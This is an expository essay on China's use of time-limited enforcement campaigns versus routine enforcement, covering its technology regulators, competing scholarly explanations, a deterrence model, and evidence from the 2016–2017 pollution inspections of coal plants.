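# Enforcement campaigns and routine law enforcement in China's regulation of technology

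## What an enforcement campaign is and how it differs from routine enforcement

An enforcement campaign is a time-limited burst of intense enforcement that higher authorities order against a chosen target. Chinese regulators have used campaigns against polluting factories and illegal immigration, and in recent years against mobile apps, recommendation algorithms, online platforms and AI services. Scholars writing in Chinese call the method *yundong*-style enforcement, after the word for a political movement, while the agencies usually call a campaign a "special action". China's technology regulators also carry out routine enforcement, in which the responsible agency inspects firms, handles cases and imposes penalties continuously under published rules.

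The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij, in *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), described the campaign as one half of a cycle. For long periods, agencies inspect little and impose weak sanctions, and regulated firms have a lot of influence. A short campaign follows, in which agencies carry out many inspections and impose tough sanctions, central authorities watch local enforcers closely, and firms lose much of their influence. The targets are politically salient, sometimes because of a recent scandal. Van Rooij ties the style to China's legal legacy and authoritarian politics but also finds versions of it in Western countries.

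A Chinese enforcement campaign typically has four features. The central government suddenly provides money and staff. Agencies that normally ignore or obstruct each other cooperate. For example, an electricity bureau may cut off power to a factory that the environmental bureau has identified as a polluter. Officials work toward clear short-term targets, such as doubling the number of inspections or penalties. National media also cover the campaign widely, which encourages the public to report violators.

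### From mass campaigns to managed campaigns

The political scientist Perry, in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*, traces the method to the Communist Party's wartime base areas of the 1930s and 1940s, where the party ran campaigns to raise production and teach people to read. After the People's Republic was founded in 1949, campaigns became a normal way of governing; one scholar writing in 1969 counted more than a hundred mass movements in twenty years. Under Mao Zedong, a campaign went through fairly uniform stages. Leaders tried out competing proposals, reduced the tasks to slogans and chose model sites. Party officials trained at those sites and then carried out the campaign in their own districts. For the most important campaigns, the party also sent in outside work teams and recruited local activists to speed up the work, bypassing local officials if necessary. The aim was to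 overcome bureaucratic inertia. Campaigns could also do enormous harm. Tens of millions of people starved in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward of 1958.

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told officials to "rely on the masses, but do not launch campaigns". Many scholars concluded that campaigns had ended, except for birth control and emergencies such as the 2003 SARS epidemic. Perry's main evidence against this view is the "New Socialist Countryside", a rural development program that the party announced in 2005. Its leaders avoided the word *yundong* ("campaign") and called it an "activity" or an "action". But the city of Xuzhou alone sent 3,078 work teams into its villages, and in some places overeager officials tore up villagers' crops or evicted people from their homes.

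Perry calls efforts of this kind managed campaigns. They keep the propaganda, the work teams and some of the coercion, but drop class struggle and the promise of instant results. They also draw freely on engineering and foreign experience, and allow more local variation.

Perry's case concerns building roads and changing village life, which is quite different from fining a software company. Ordinary people also play a much smaller part in a technology campaign, mostly by filing complaints. But the official vocabulary carried over ("special action" uses the same substitute word that Perry noticed), and so did the way the party mobilizes its own officials. *Campaign-style enforcement*, a study of poverty relief in one county in southwestern China under Xi Jinping, describes how this mobilization works. The county set up a "leading group" under its party secretary, with members from agriculture,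 finance, education and the armed police, as well as a deputy head of the party's disciplinary body. Punishing an official who stalled had previously required a written report, a committee discussion and a referral, which left plenty of time for lobbying or bribery. The new group could hold that official to account directly.

### The three main agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) belongs to both the Communist Party and the state. It began mainly as a regulator of online content. WilmerHale's *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes how later legislation extended the CAC's remit to data security, personal information, transfers of data abroad and security reviews of network products. The CAC can fine companies and have content and accounts removed. It can also open a cybersecurity review, as it did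 with the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021 and the American chip maker Micron in 2023. As a milder measure, it can formally summon a firm to a regulatory interview (*yuetan*), where officials tell the firm what to correct.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises telecoms and mobile apps. It has technical tests run on apps, publishes the names of those that fail, and sets a deadline for fixing them. If the developer does not comply, the ministry can have the app removed from app stores or cut off its network access. Deng reported in *Beijing orders fresh batch of apps* in November 2021 that the ministry had named 38 apps, some of them run by Tencent and Alibaba, and given the developers until November 9 to fix the problems.

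The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition and consumer law, mainly through formal investigations, orders to stop a practice, and fines. In 2024 it issued rules on unfair competition online, covering newer practices such as taking data unlawfully or placing fake orders with a rival to get it into trouble. SAMR's *关于《网络反不正当竞争暂行规定》的解读* (2024), its official explanation of those rules, calls for regular supervision that is transparent and predictable, which is more or less the opposite of a campaign.

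The agencies also run joint campaigns. In November 2024 all three and the Ministry of Public Security launched one on the algorithms of large platforms, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*.

### How a routine case runs

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) is the general statute for routine penalties of every kind. The CAC has had its own more detailed procedure rules since June 2023. Together they show what a firm can expect outside a campaign.

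A case normally starts locally, when a cyberspace office at county level or above opens it after an inspection, a complaint, a referral from another department, or an assignment from a higher office. In a campaign, central authorities first choose a problem, and local officials then look for firms that have it.

The rules on evidence are fairly strict. At least two qualified officers must be present and show identification. They can collect documents, electronic data, witness statements and forensic opinions. Before the office formally opens a case, they may ask questions, inspect and test, but not restrict the target's personal or property rights. In a campaign, officials can demand changes on much weaker grounds. In its 2022 campaign on algorithms, the CAC told officials to order corrections wherever they found "incomplete measures, inadequate implementation, or unsatisfactory results".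 A company could fit that description without breaking any particular rule. The CAC also prescribed punishment for actual violations.

The law requires a penalty to be proportionate to the facts, the circumstances and the social harm. Agencies may rely only on published provisions and may not fine a firm twice for the same violation. The CAC must tell the firm what penalty it proposes and hear the firm's response. Its leaders discuss major cases together, and in some of them a qualified lawyer must review the decision before the CAC issues it. According to WilmerHale, the time limit is 90 days from the formal opening of the case, with 60 more for complex cases and a further extension for the most complex. The statutory range of penalties stays the same during a campaign, but officials need results by the campaign's end date, and according to van Rooij, sanctions are tougher in these periods.

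A firm that disagrees with a penalty can ask for administrative reconsideration, a review inside the government, or sue. If the penalty was unlawful and caused damage, the firm can claim compensation. For heavier penalties, including large fines, loss of a license and suspension of business, the National People's Congress also gave firms the right to a hearing before the decision. Firms have five working days to request a hearing under the CAC's rules.

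All of these rights also apply to formal penalties imposed during a campaign. But much of what a campaign produces is orders to correct something by a deadline, and the statute does not name such orders among its types of penalty or among the decisions that entitle a firm to a hearing. So a company may redesign its product under pressure without reaching the stage at which most of its procedural rights begin.

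### How a campaign runs

A campaign begins with a notice from the center, addressed to officials. The CAC sent its algorithm notice of April 8, 2022 to the cyberspace offices of the provincial party committees. In translation it is DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022). The campaign was to last until early December and had five tasks:

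- companies inspect themselves and correct what they find
- officials carry out on-site inspections
- companies register their algorithms with the regulator
- companies appoint staff responsible for algorithm security
- companies fix remaining problems within a set time

Officials also had to put the campaign on their schedule of key work, and the CAC warned them not to leak information or favor friends and relatives. The notice contains no quota for inspections or fines, so if officials had numerical targets, those targets came from another source.

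Local offices then adapt the order, so the results can differ a good deal from place to place. In 2022 the CAC led joint inspections of some companies and left local offices to inspect others as conditions in their region allowed. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that during the 2026 campaign on AI applications, authorities in Beijing directed platforms to upgrade their content-review systems, while those in Shanghai pushed platforms to audit themselves and published material explaining AI risks to the public.

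A 2019 campaign on mobile apps shows the next stages most clearly, because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2019) gave dates for each. Its notice, dated October 31, listed eight problems, including collecting personal data without consent, shutting an app down when the user refuses an irrelevant permission, and making accounts hard to delete.

The ministry released the notice on November 6, and companies had until November 10 to check themselves against the list. App stores had to check the apps they distributed and remove those whose developers refused to make changes.

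From November 11 to 30, outside testing agencies examined a selection of apps, concentrating on popular ones. If the public complained strongly about an app and the developer disputed the complaint, a panel of users and experts could review it.

The ministry set aside December 1 to 20 for acting against violators. Its measures ranged from ordering a company to correct the problem, to naming it publicly and removing its app from app stores, to cutting off the app's network access. A company that received a formal penalty could also end up on an official list of badly managed or dishonest telecoms businesses. The schedule covered just over seven weeks, from the notice to the end of the campaign.

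Campaigns can overrun their timetables. The joint algorithm campaign of November 2024 gave companies until the end of December to examine themselves, and scheduled checks for January and a final assessment by February 14, 2025. In March, MLex's *12 platforms, websites in Shanghai urged to fix algorithm flaws following inspections* (2025) reported that the Shanghai authorities were still telling platforms what to fix and planning follow-up inspections. The CAC did not announce its findings until May 22, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*.

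In the last stage, officials publish a tally. By early September 2026 the AI campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, and officials had acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. MIIT's figures on apps are more informative because they include milder outcomes. CGTN's *MIIT* (2020) reported in October 2020 that the ministry had inspected about 320,000 apps, told more than 1,100 companies to make changes, and removed 34 apps whose developers refused. Most of the companies seem to have only had to make corrections.

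Tallies like these measure how much work officials and platforms did. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from them without knowing how many violations there were at the start and how many came back afterwards.

### Where the two overlap

Campaigns in technology regulation usually enforce existing rules, so lawfulness is mostly not what separates them from routine enforcement. The 2022 algorithm campaign came about five weeks after the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, DigiChina translation) took effect on March 1, and one of its stated aims was to put those rules into practice. MIIT based its 2019 campaign on the Cybersecurity Law and several older regulations. Under the penalty statute, only laws, administrative regulations and government rules can create a penalty, so a campaign notice can direct officials to use their powers more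 forcefully but cannot lawfully give them new ones.

Habicht, who studied campaigns against illegal immigration, came to a similar view. According to the University of Cologne's summary of that work, the Chinese government understands that campaigns need legal norms to legitimize them, since purely political campaigns would hurt the economy. Pollution control is a partial exception, because local governments have at times closed whole areas, including factories that were obeying the law.

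The size of a fine also does not show whether it came from a campaign or from routine enforcement. SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 through a formal antitrust case, with an investigation and a written decision under the Anti-Monopoly Law. It did so during a political crackdown on platform companies. The CAC's procedure rules allow for this kind of mixture, since a higher office can assign a case to a lower one, and the case then goes through the ordinary steps.

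The two modes can also target the same firms for the same conduct at the same time, which is known as two-track enforcement. Campaigns can also become routine. The CAC now plans a yearly series called "Clear and Bright" (*Qinglang*). Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* translates the notice for one of the 2026 campaigns, which targeted malicious rumors about companies for two months. A campaign that repeats until it works as a standing institution is called a regularized campaign, and *Regularized campaigns as a new institution for effective governance* applies the term to China's central environmental inspections. Such campaigns fit van Rooij's definition less well, because a firm that expects inspectors to return next year has less reason to expect a lax period in between.

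## Why the Chinese state uses campaigns

China's leadership keeps ordering campaigns even though its regulators have permanent staff, detailed statutes and the power to fine firms at any time of year. Scholars have offered at least five explanations. These overlap a good deal, but they differ on what goes wrong with routine enforcement and whether China will ever stop using campaigns. Four come from research on political history, government organization or pollution. The legal scholar Angela Zhang built the fifth around technology companies.

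### What the ruler cannot see

In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, the sociologist Xueguang Zhou argues that Chinese rulers have always wanted central control over a territory so large and varied that local officials must adapt orders to govern at all. As orders and reports pass through a long chain of command, the center gradually loses track of what its officials are doing, and supervising them closely takes too many resources. At some point the leaders suspend the routine, direct everyone's attention to one goal, and return to routine when the campaign becomes too burdensome.

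Zhou's main example comes from the historian Philip Kuhn's 1990 book about a sorcery scare under the Qing dynasty. In March 1768, people in southern China began accusing unknown travelers of "soulstealing", a form of black magic. Local officials investigated, recognized that some confessions were coerced, and correctly concluded that the incidents were isolated and had no political meaning.

Officials had to decide what to tell the emperor. If they reported a false alarm, they would seem to lack judgment, but if they stayed quiet and the emperor heard the rumors some other way, they risked a serious charge of concealment. The Qianlong Emperor understood these incentives and assumed that officials in the field always played down trouble. So when he learned of the sorcery cases, he took them for the cover of a rebellion, and he took his officials' silence as proof that they were shirking. He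 ordered a hunt for the ringleaders and severely punished officials he suspected of evasion. The rest abandoned their judgment and went looking for conspirators. By November it was clear that there were none. The emperor called off the campaign and punished some senior officials as scapegoats.

He had no easy way to check the facts himself. A single governor-general was responsible for more than seventy million people, over twice the population of France at the time.

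The 1768 case is a poor argument for campaigns, because the officials who played down the danger were right and the emperor was wrong. The campaign made them obey him but didn't give him better information. It may even have made his information worse, because once officials knew what he believed, they had even less reason to contradict him. Officials can also be wrong to play down a danger. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) describes how local officials in Wuhan ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings about a new disease for weeks, before the central leadership stepped in and imposed drastic measures nationwide. The results in Wuhan were disastrous, but from the capital the officials' behavior would have looked much the same as it did in 1768.

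Officials go along with campaigns readily because their careers depend on pleasing their superiors. Zhou contrasts them with the bureaucrats in Max Weber's theory, who follow fixed rules and can appeal to those rules against their bosses. A Chinese official's career depends much more on what superiors think, and few rules protect an official who displeases them. In ordinary times this dependence makes officials cautious, which slows routine government, and they spend a lot of effort cultivating patrons. But when a superior's wishes become clear, the same dependence makes officials rush to carry them out, so campaigns move quickly and often go too far. The emperor complained that if he was strict in one or two cases, his officials would "all scurry to be strict".

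In Zhou's account, the Communist Party now has the role the emperor once had. Its committees run parallel to the government departments and outrank them, so the party can make several departments work together. For several months around the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, one province sent officials from its own offices to every township near the capital, and the counties there sent officials to every village.

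Zhou expects campaigns in three situations: when a crisis overwhelms normal procedures, when a crisis exposes failures in those procedures, and when leaders change policy and the bureaucracy is slow to adapt. Almost any campaign would fit one of these in hindsight, so the list does not help much in predicting when the next one will come.

Zhou also claims that campaigns lose their force as they become more frequent and turn into routine, a claim that is easier to test. The evidence for it so far is mixed at best. According to *Regularized campaigns as a new institution for effective governance*, China's central environmental inspections narrowed the gap in compliance between economically powerful firms and others, even in the periods between inspections.

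### Imperial habit or revolutionary inheritance

The sociologist Feng Shizheng starts his explanation in 1949 rather than in the Qing dynasty. *论基层运动型治理* (Ouyang 2014), an article on campaigns in local government, summarizes his theory. Feng describes the People's Republic as a "revolutionary indoctrination polity". Such a regime believes that its mission is to transform society, and it claims the right to rule on the grounds that it has the extraordinary abilities this mission requires. It is therefore under heavy pressure to produce results. The revolution also left it with an organization that can override rules, routines and professional boundaries, which it uses from time to time.

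According to this theory, no single campaign can last, because officials begin to pursue goals other than the original one and political demands crowd out expertise. The state therefore has to return to ordinary administration until the next campaign.

Both starting points have historical support. Li, in *Mass Movements and Rural Governance in Communist China, 1945-76*, finds that the party adopted mass movements as a strategy during the revolution and kept using them to govern long after it had won, which fits Feng's account. But a historian interviewed for Asia for Educators' *China Achieves a Modern State* points out that late-imperial governments also often relied on extraordinary mobilizations of resources and manpower. The two are fairly easy to reconcile, because Zhou regards the Leninist party as a major upgrade of the imperial method. The party may have used an old technique with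 a much stronger organization.

Feng's and Zhou's theories differ mainly on whether campaigns will last. Feng expects campaigns to become milder and rarer as the regime's revolutionary aura fades, and finally to disappear. Zhou's theory implies that they will persist, because the country will stay large and centrally governed.

Feng has so far been right that campaigns would become milder. The managed campaigns that Perry described dropped class struggle, and a software developer who ignores an app campaign risks removal from the app stores rather than detention. Feng seems to have been wrong that campaigns would become less frequent, at least online. By 2013, *中國網絡的運動式治理*, an article on internet "special actions", already treated them as a familiar part of Chinese internet governance, and the CAC now plans a series every year. This assessment depends heavily on what counts as a campaign,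 though. A two-month action against online rumors has little in common with the Cultural Revolution, and if only upheavals of that kind count, Feng's forecast has held up well.

Ouyang disagrees with both Feng and Zhou, arguing that campaigns are part of the normal bureaucracy in local government rather than an interruption of it. Ouyang had a relative in a county tourism bureau in central China who talked mostly about work unrelated to tourism, such as demolition and industrial parks. The county had declared March 2013 a month for a big push on land acquisition and demolition, and every department had to help clear a certain amount of land. A deputy party secretary ran the campaign's headquarters. Officials needed little ideological persuasion to take part, because the results affected their pay and promotion. Ordinary people were hardly involved. When the job was done, the county moved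 on to its next priority.

This is probably the best description of the smaller technology campaigns, which also work mainly by making one task a priority for officials. But a county can carry out its superiors' wishes very effectively and achieve little else. In 2012 the same county had farmhouses along its main roads repainted and their roofs remodeled in a uniform style. One township went 60 million yuan into debt for this work, and villagers who wanted irrigation repairs and better roads quarreled with the officials who came to renovate their houses.

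### Too few resources or too little control

A more practical explanation is that agencies lack the resources to enforce the rules all the time, so they concentrate enforcement in short periods. *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2015) develops a version of this idea from China's energy-saving and emission-reduction policy under the Five-Year Plan for 2006–2010. It examines "decoupling", where an organization has a rule on paper but does something else in practice. A campaign can bring practice back in line with the rule by adding resources and by shifting power, so that the people responsible for the rule can overrule those who stand in the way. Liu and colleagues found that campaigns can improve compliance when the government provides incentives and sets up a clear hierarchy of political authority, so publicity alone should achieve little.

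Ren (2020), in *运动式治理与制度建设*, adds that a country in transition has to keep order while it builds new institutions. Studying the reform of land use after 1978, Ren argues that campaigns dealt with urgent problems while the government was still working out permanent rules, and gave it more room for trial and error. The same argument could apply to AI and other new technologies, where rules are often recent or missing. But it would also imply that campaigns fade once the rules exist, whereas the CAC launched its 2022 algorithm campaign just after the new rules took effect.

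The political scientist Denise van der Kamp thinks a shortage of resources no longer explains much about why the state uses campaigns. *Clean Air at What Cost?* opens with the case of Linyi, a city in Shandong province. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned its mayor after inspectors found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production. At midnight the authorities cut off the electricity to a whole industrial park without notice, including companies that regulators had verified as compliant. They later told 412 more factories to reduce output. The stoppages lasted for months, until a looming debt crisis forced the city to relent. The air did get cleaner, but a senior local official estimated that the city lost 60,000 jobs and that companies defaulted on 100 billion yuan in loans.

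Van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation". The state imposes the same crude restrictions on everyone, lets officials use highly coercive means, and does not explain why it has picked a particular firm. Linyi was an extreme case, but between 2010 and 2015 the government forced thousands of factories in 11 polluting industries to stop or reduce production, in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities.

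Van der Kamp explains the closure of factories that obey the law as a response to a principal-agent problem. The central government needs local officials to enforce its rules, but they know more than it does and often prefer to protect local industry. To check that officials are applying emission standards properly, Beijing has to inspect many different factories in many places, whereas if it orders closures, it only has to check whether the factories are closed. Closures also produce results sooner, so a single look at the city's air will show whether officials obeyed. The order is severe because it is meant to control officials, even though it falls on firms. Van der Kamp takes these measures as a sign of weakness, since a government that could trust its officials would not need to be so crude.

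The evidence against the resource explanation is fairly strong for the period van der Kamp studied. Chinese government revenue exceeds 20% of GDP, environmental agencies gained staff, and spending on inspections rose sharply after 2012. Major industrial polluters have devices that measure their emissions in real time. Yet the shutdowns continued alongside enforcement of ordinary standards. Van der Kamp accepts that blunt measures seemed a necessary corrective in the 1980s and 1990s, when environmental agencies were weak. Liu and colleagues' theory could therefore explain that earlier stage well, and their point about shifting power is quite close to hers.

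Goron raised the best objection in *Clean Air at What Cost?*, an interview about the book. Van der Kamp's own data show more blunt force regulation in places with low revenue per person, as one would expect if poor agencies used it to save money. She replied that her data cover orders from national ministries, with lists of firms to close, and not measures that local officials chose for themselves. Shutdowns also take so many jobs and so much tax revenue from poor areas that local officials would hardly choose them just to save on inspectors. But she granted that national leaders might order blunt measures because these take fewer resources than enforcing standards, so that version of the objection still stands.

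In the interview, one local official also told her that blanket shutdowns help bureaucrats hide past failures. If an inspector finds one firm breaking the law, somebody will ask which official let it happen, but nobody asks when the state punishes every firm. This is awkward for her theory, because it means blunt force can make officials obey the current order while protecting them from blame for years of neglect.

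It is less clear how far this applies to technology. Beijing can summon a handful of large platforms directly, without relying on hundreds of city governments, and in most technology campaigns regulators tell firms to correct specific problems instead of closing every firm. But officials may well have the same preference for things that are easy to check, since they can count deleted posts and removed apps much more easily than they can judge whether a recommendation algorithm treats people fairly.

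### Swings between laxity and harshness

Zhang's model has four groups of actors: the top leaders, the regulators, the firms and the public. The leaders have enormous power but are generalists with limited time, so they leave most decisions to specialized agencies, which watch for signals from the leaders. While the leaders are promoting innovation and growth, no regulator wants to be the one who holds back a successful industry, and bad news reaches the leaders slowly. Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has made this worse, because officials fear making mistakes and avoid taking the initiative.

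Firms take advantage of the situation by lobbying the leadership, giving politically connected people a stake in the business, and playing agencies off against each other. The financial company Ant, for instance, presented itself as a technology firm to avoid financial regulation. The public could in principle warn of problems, but censorship muffles complaints until people are angry enough to protest.

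Eventually a problem becomes too big to hide. The leaders step in, and agencies that had held back now compete to look tough and to take over each other's jurisdiction. Courts do little to restrain them, since Chinese companies rarely sue regulators. Zhang contrasts this with the United States, where a federal judge dismissed the federal and state antitrust suits against Facebook in June 2021 despite strong public pressure to rein in the big technology companies. American policy also changes with the political mood, but judges slow the changes.

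Zhang's model fits the platform crackdown that began in 2020, but it was developed to explain that crackdown, so later events are a fairer test. In a later interview, The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang described Chinese regulation as repeated cycles of easing and tightening. The interviewer noted Zhang's view that regulators were then fairly lax about AI, to give Chinese firms an advantage over foreign rivals. The 2026 campaign on AI applications could be the start of the next tightening. The yearly special actions are harder to explain with this model because they happen whether or not there is a crisis.

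### Where the explanations conflict

Only Feng made a clear forecast, but the five theories imply different futures:

| Theory | Why leaders use campaigns | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Routine bureaucracy cannot deliver central control over so large a country | Campaigns continue, but weaken if they become routine |
| Feng | A revolutionary regime keeps its old way of working | Campaigns become milder and rarer, then disappear |
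| Liu and colleagues | Rules and practice have drifted apart | Campaigns work if they bring incentives and clear authority |
| van der Kamp | Leaders cannot trust local officials to apply standards | Crude measures continue even when agencies are well funded |
| Zhang | Bad news reaches the top late, and courts do not restrain the reaction | Long lax periods end in sudden crackdowns |

Van der Kamp and Zhang disagree most sharply, even though both write about superiors who lack information. In van der Kamp's cases, enforcement is weak because local officials disobey, while in Zhang's it is weak because regulators obey too well, since the leaders wanted growth and nobody dared to spoil it. Better monitoring of officials would help with disobedience, and van der Kamp sees some promise in real-time emissions data and in promoting officials for environmental results. But monitoring would do little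 about regulators who faithfully follow a bad signal from the leaders. The leaders would instead need people who can safely tell them they are wrong, or courts that can stop the leaders from overreacting.

Van der Kamp's theory seems stronger for factories scattered across hundreds of cities, and Zhang's for a few national platforms. Ouyang's simple account, in which officials work through a list of priorities, may be enough to explain the small campaigns that the CAC runs every year.

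### A hypothetical firm

Firms will respond to the incentives that campaigns create, whatever the state's reasons for running campaigns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm earns an extra 100,000 yuan a month by breaking a rule. In a routine month, it has a 2% chance of a 500,000-yuan fine, so the expected penalty is 10,000 yuan and breaking the rule is profitable. In a campaign month, the chance rises to 40% and the fine to 1,000,000 yuan, so the expected penalty is 400,000 yuan and the firm is better off complying.

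If a firm knows a campaign's dates, it will comply during the campaign and break the rules again afterwards, so three months of campaigns a year would give the state three months of compliance.

Now suppose that a campaign may strike in any month without warning, with probability *p*, and that the firm has to decide before it finds out. Its expected penalty is

(1 − *p*) × 10,000 + *p* × 400,000 = 10,000 + 390,000*p*.

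This exceeds 100,000 yuan once *p* is greater than 90,000 / 390,000, or about 23%. At 25%, which still means three campaign months in an average year, the expected penalty is 107,500 yuan, so the firm complies all year round. Keeping the dates secret therefore raises compliance from three months a year to twelve.

The drawback is that the firm can no longer predict its penalties. It used to know which months would bring a campaign, but now the expected penalty for breaking the rules could be either 10,000 or 400,000 yuan in any month. This may not matter to a firm that can be sure it is complying, but campaign orders are often vague, and officials in a hurry make mistakes. Suppose a law-abiding firm has a 10% chance of wrongly receiving the 1,000,000-yuan fine in a campaign month. Complying then saves it only 300,000 yuan in such a month instead of 400,000, and *p*, the chance of a campaign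 in a given month, has to exceed 31% before constant compliance pays. If the campaign hits every firm equally hard, as in Linyi, complying saves nothing in a campaign month and at most 10,000 yuan in a routine one, so it never pays, however likely a campaign is. A factory owner gave van der Kamp a similar reason for refusing to move into a "cleaner" industrial park, doubting that even this would make the factory clean enough for the government.

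Steady enforcement could deter the firm just as well. With a fine of 1,000,000 yuan, any monthly chance of detection above 10% would be enough. Surprise campaigns at the 23% threshold catch a violating firm in about 11% of months on average, so they require no less detection than steady enforcement. They have an advantage only over campaigns with known dates. But steady enforcement needs officials who keep inspecting when Beijing is not paying attention, and Zhou and van der Kamp say the central government cannot count on this.

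Real campaigns are partly predictable. In 2019, the MIIT gave app developers only a few days' notice of a campaign, but it also published the end date. A surprise start does not deter a firm that knows when the campaign will end, unless officials also punish earlier violations or the firm expects another campaign soon. The calculation also assumes that the firm can switch between complying and violating at no cost. A firm that has redesigned its product to comply may not bother to change it back.

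Surprise inspections are not unusual. Tax authorities also audit without notice, and taxpayers can still look up the rules and penalties. In the example, however, the fine for the same violation also doubles during a campaign. That is harder to defend under a penalty law that requires punishment to fit the facts, circumstances and harm.

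## Pollution inspections and whether compliance outlasts a campaign

The hypothetical firm broke the rules again as soon as a campaign with known dates ended, but real firms may behave differently. Compliance that continues after a campaign ends is known as residual deterrence. To measure it, researchers need to know what firms did before, during and after the campaign. In most areas of regulation, the only records come from inspectors, who record few violations when they aren't looking for them. The evidence on pollution is much better because sensors keep recording after the inspectors leave.

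China has two main sets of air-pollution sensors. Public air-quality stations, about five in an average city, publish hourly readings. Under a program the environment ministry launched in 2013, about 30,000 major polluters have devices in their smokestacks that measure particles, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. These plants produce more than 75% of China's industrial emissions. To prevent cheating, outside companies install the devices, cameras film the area around the clock, and officials must check the equipment at least once a month.

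The smokestack data still have problems. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared them with satellite measurements after stricter limits for coal plants took effect in July 2014. The smokestack monitors recorded a 13.9% fall in sulfur dioxide, but the satellites showed a fall only about half as large on average. Satellites also pick up pollution from other sources, so the difference doesn't prove that plants cheated. The State Council's monitoring regulations, in force since January 1, 2026, aim to ensure the quality of such data and also cover firms' own monitoring.

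### The inspections of 2016 and 2017

On the worst day of January 2013, fine-particle pollution in Beijing reached nearly 22 times the World Health Organization's guideline. In July 2015 the central leadership announced that it would send environmental inspection teams, modeled on those in its anti-corruption campaign, around the country. After a trial in Hebei province at the start of 2016, the teams visited the rest of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions in four batches, finishing by September 2017.

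*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu 2020) describes how an inspection visit worked. The provincial government learned the details at most six weeks in advance. The team then stayed for about a month, inspected factories without warning, and invited complaints through hotlines, mailboxes and social media. It passed the complaints to the city's environmental bureau and monitored the bureau's response. After the visit, the team reported its findings to the province, and each city had 30 days to submit a plan for fixing the problems.

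The inspectors investigated more than 135,000 complaints and punished over 29,000 companies. The fines came to 1.4 billion yuan, or only about 50,000 yuan per company. The authorities also detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable, which fits van der Kamp's view that such measures are largely a way to control officials.

Central inspections had impressive results in some individual cases. Laoganma, a popular chili sauce maker, is a major taxpayer in Guiyang. To attract one of its plants, a local government had taken responsibility for the company's pollution control and signed a contract limiting inspections by the environmental bureau. Neighbors complained about greasy fumes for years with little success. When the central team arrived in April 2017, it received 19 complaints about Laoganma in three days. Officials summoned the company repeatedly that year, and it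 reportedly solved the problem eventually by changing its technology and moving a factory.

But a campaign can report high totals shortly before a disaster. In Bloomberg Opinion, Angela Zhang recalls that in 2007, after several scandals over exported goods, the Chinese government closed 180 food plants and found more than 23,000 violations of food-safety rules. A year later, hundreds of thousands of babies fell ill from milk powder containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted milk appear richer in protein. The 2007 campaign may still have helped, since the plants it closed may well have been dangerous. But the number of closures, like other campaign tallies, didn't measure how much unsafe food was still on sale. For the same reason, the sensor data are a better guide to the effect of the 2016 and 2017 inspections than the count of 29,000 punished companies.

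### What happened at the coal plants

Karplus and Wu followed 973 coal power plants in 89 cities across six provinces from May 2014 to May 2018. They measured sulfur dioxide, which harms the heart and lungs. Vehicles emit little of it and it doesn't stay in the air for long, so readings near a plant mostly reflect the plant's recent emissions. Smokestack data were available for very few plants when the inspections began, so they used readings from the nearest public station. In Henan province, where they could compare the two sources, the readings matched closely.

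Because the inspections reached different provinces at different times, Karplus and Wu could compare the change in pollution around plants in each batch of inspected cities with the change over the same weeks in cities that inspectors weren't visiting. They used the period from seven to twelve weeks before the inspectors arrived as the baseline, in case plants heard about the visit and cleaned up early. They also weighted the comparison plants so that the two groups were similar in characteristics such as location, age, ownership and earlier pollution.

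This design works only if the center did not order the provinces by their pollution trends. That seems plausible, since every province would eventually be inspected and the center tried to keep the order unpredictable.

Karplus and Wu found that sulfur dioxide near the plants fell by about 22–24% (25–27 log points) while the inspectors were in town. The drop lasted about a month and was about as large as the reductions required by a recent national emission standard.

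Pollution then rose again, at a speed that depends on the measure. Karplus and Wu (2019), an earlier version of the study, put the return to previous levels at about two months. In the raw averages for all Chinese cities, the gap between inspected and other cities also closes about eight weeks after the inspectors leave. In the statistical estimates for the coal plants, pollution takes longer to return to its old level, between 24 and 36 weeks after the visit.

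Even a temporary drop in pollution benefits people living nearby, and the benefit is larger if pollution rebounds slowly. Suppose that pollution falls by 25% for five weeks and then climbs back in a straight line over eight weeks. Average pollution for the year would be about 4% lower. If the climb took 30 weeks, the average would be nearly 10% lower. But each province received only one full inspection in this period, so the benefit would disappear the following year.

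Sulfur dioxide around these plants also declined gradually from 2015 to 2018. Other research attributes this decline to stricter national emission standards, and Karplus and Wu found no sign that the inspections contributed to it. The ordinary rules seem to have produced more lasting change than the campaign did.

### Why the plants went back

About 80% of the plants already had a scrubber, a device that removes nearly all the sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas when it works properly. Running one takes labor and energy, which by one estimate cost about a quarter of a generator's profit margin, so a plant can save money by leaving its scrubber off.

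Karplus and Wu couldn't observe whether plants were running their scrubbers, so they tested the main alternative explanation for the drop in sulfur dioxide, that plants produced less electricity. At plants without equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, emissions of these gases rise and fall with output. They fell by only 3–7% at such plants during the inspections, far too little to explain the drop in sulfur dioxide. Most of that drop must have come from scrubbers that plants switched on for the inspectors. After the inspections, output rose to 3–6% above its earlier level for nearly six months, probably because plants were making up for lost production.

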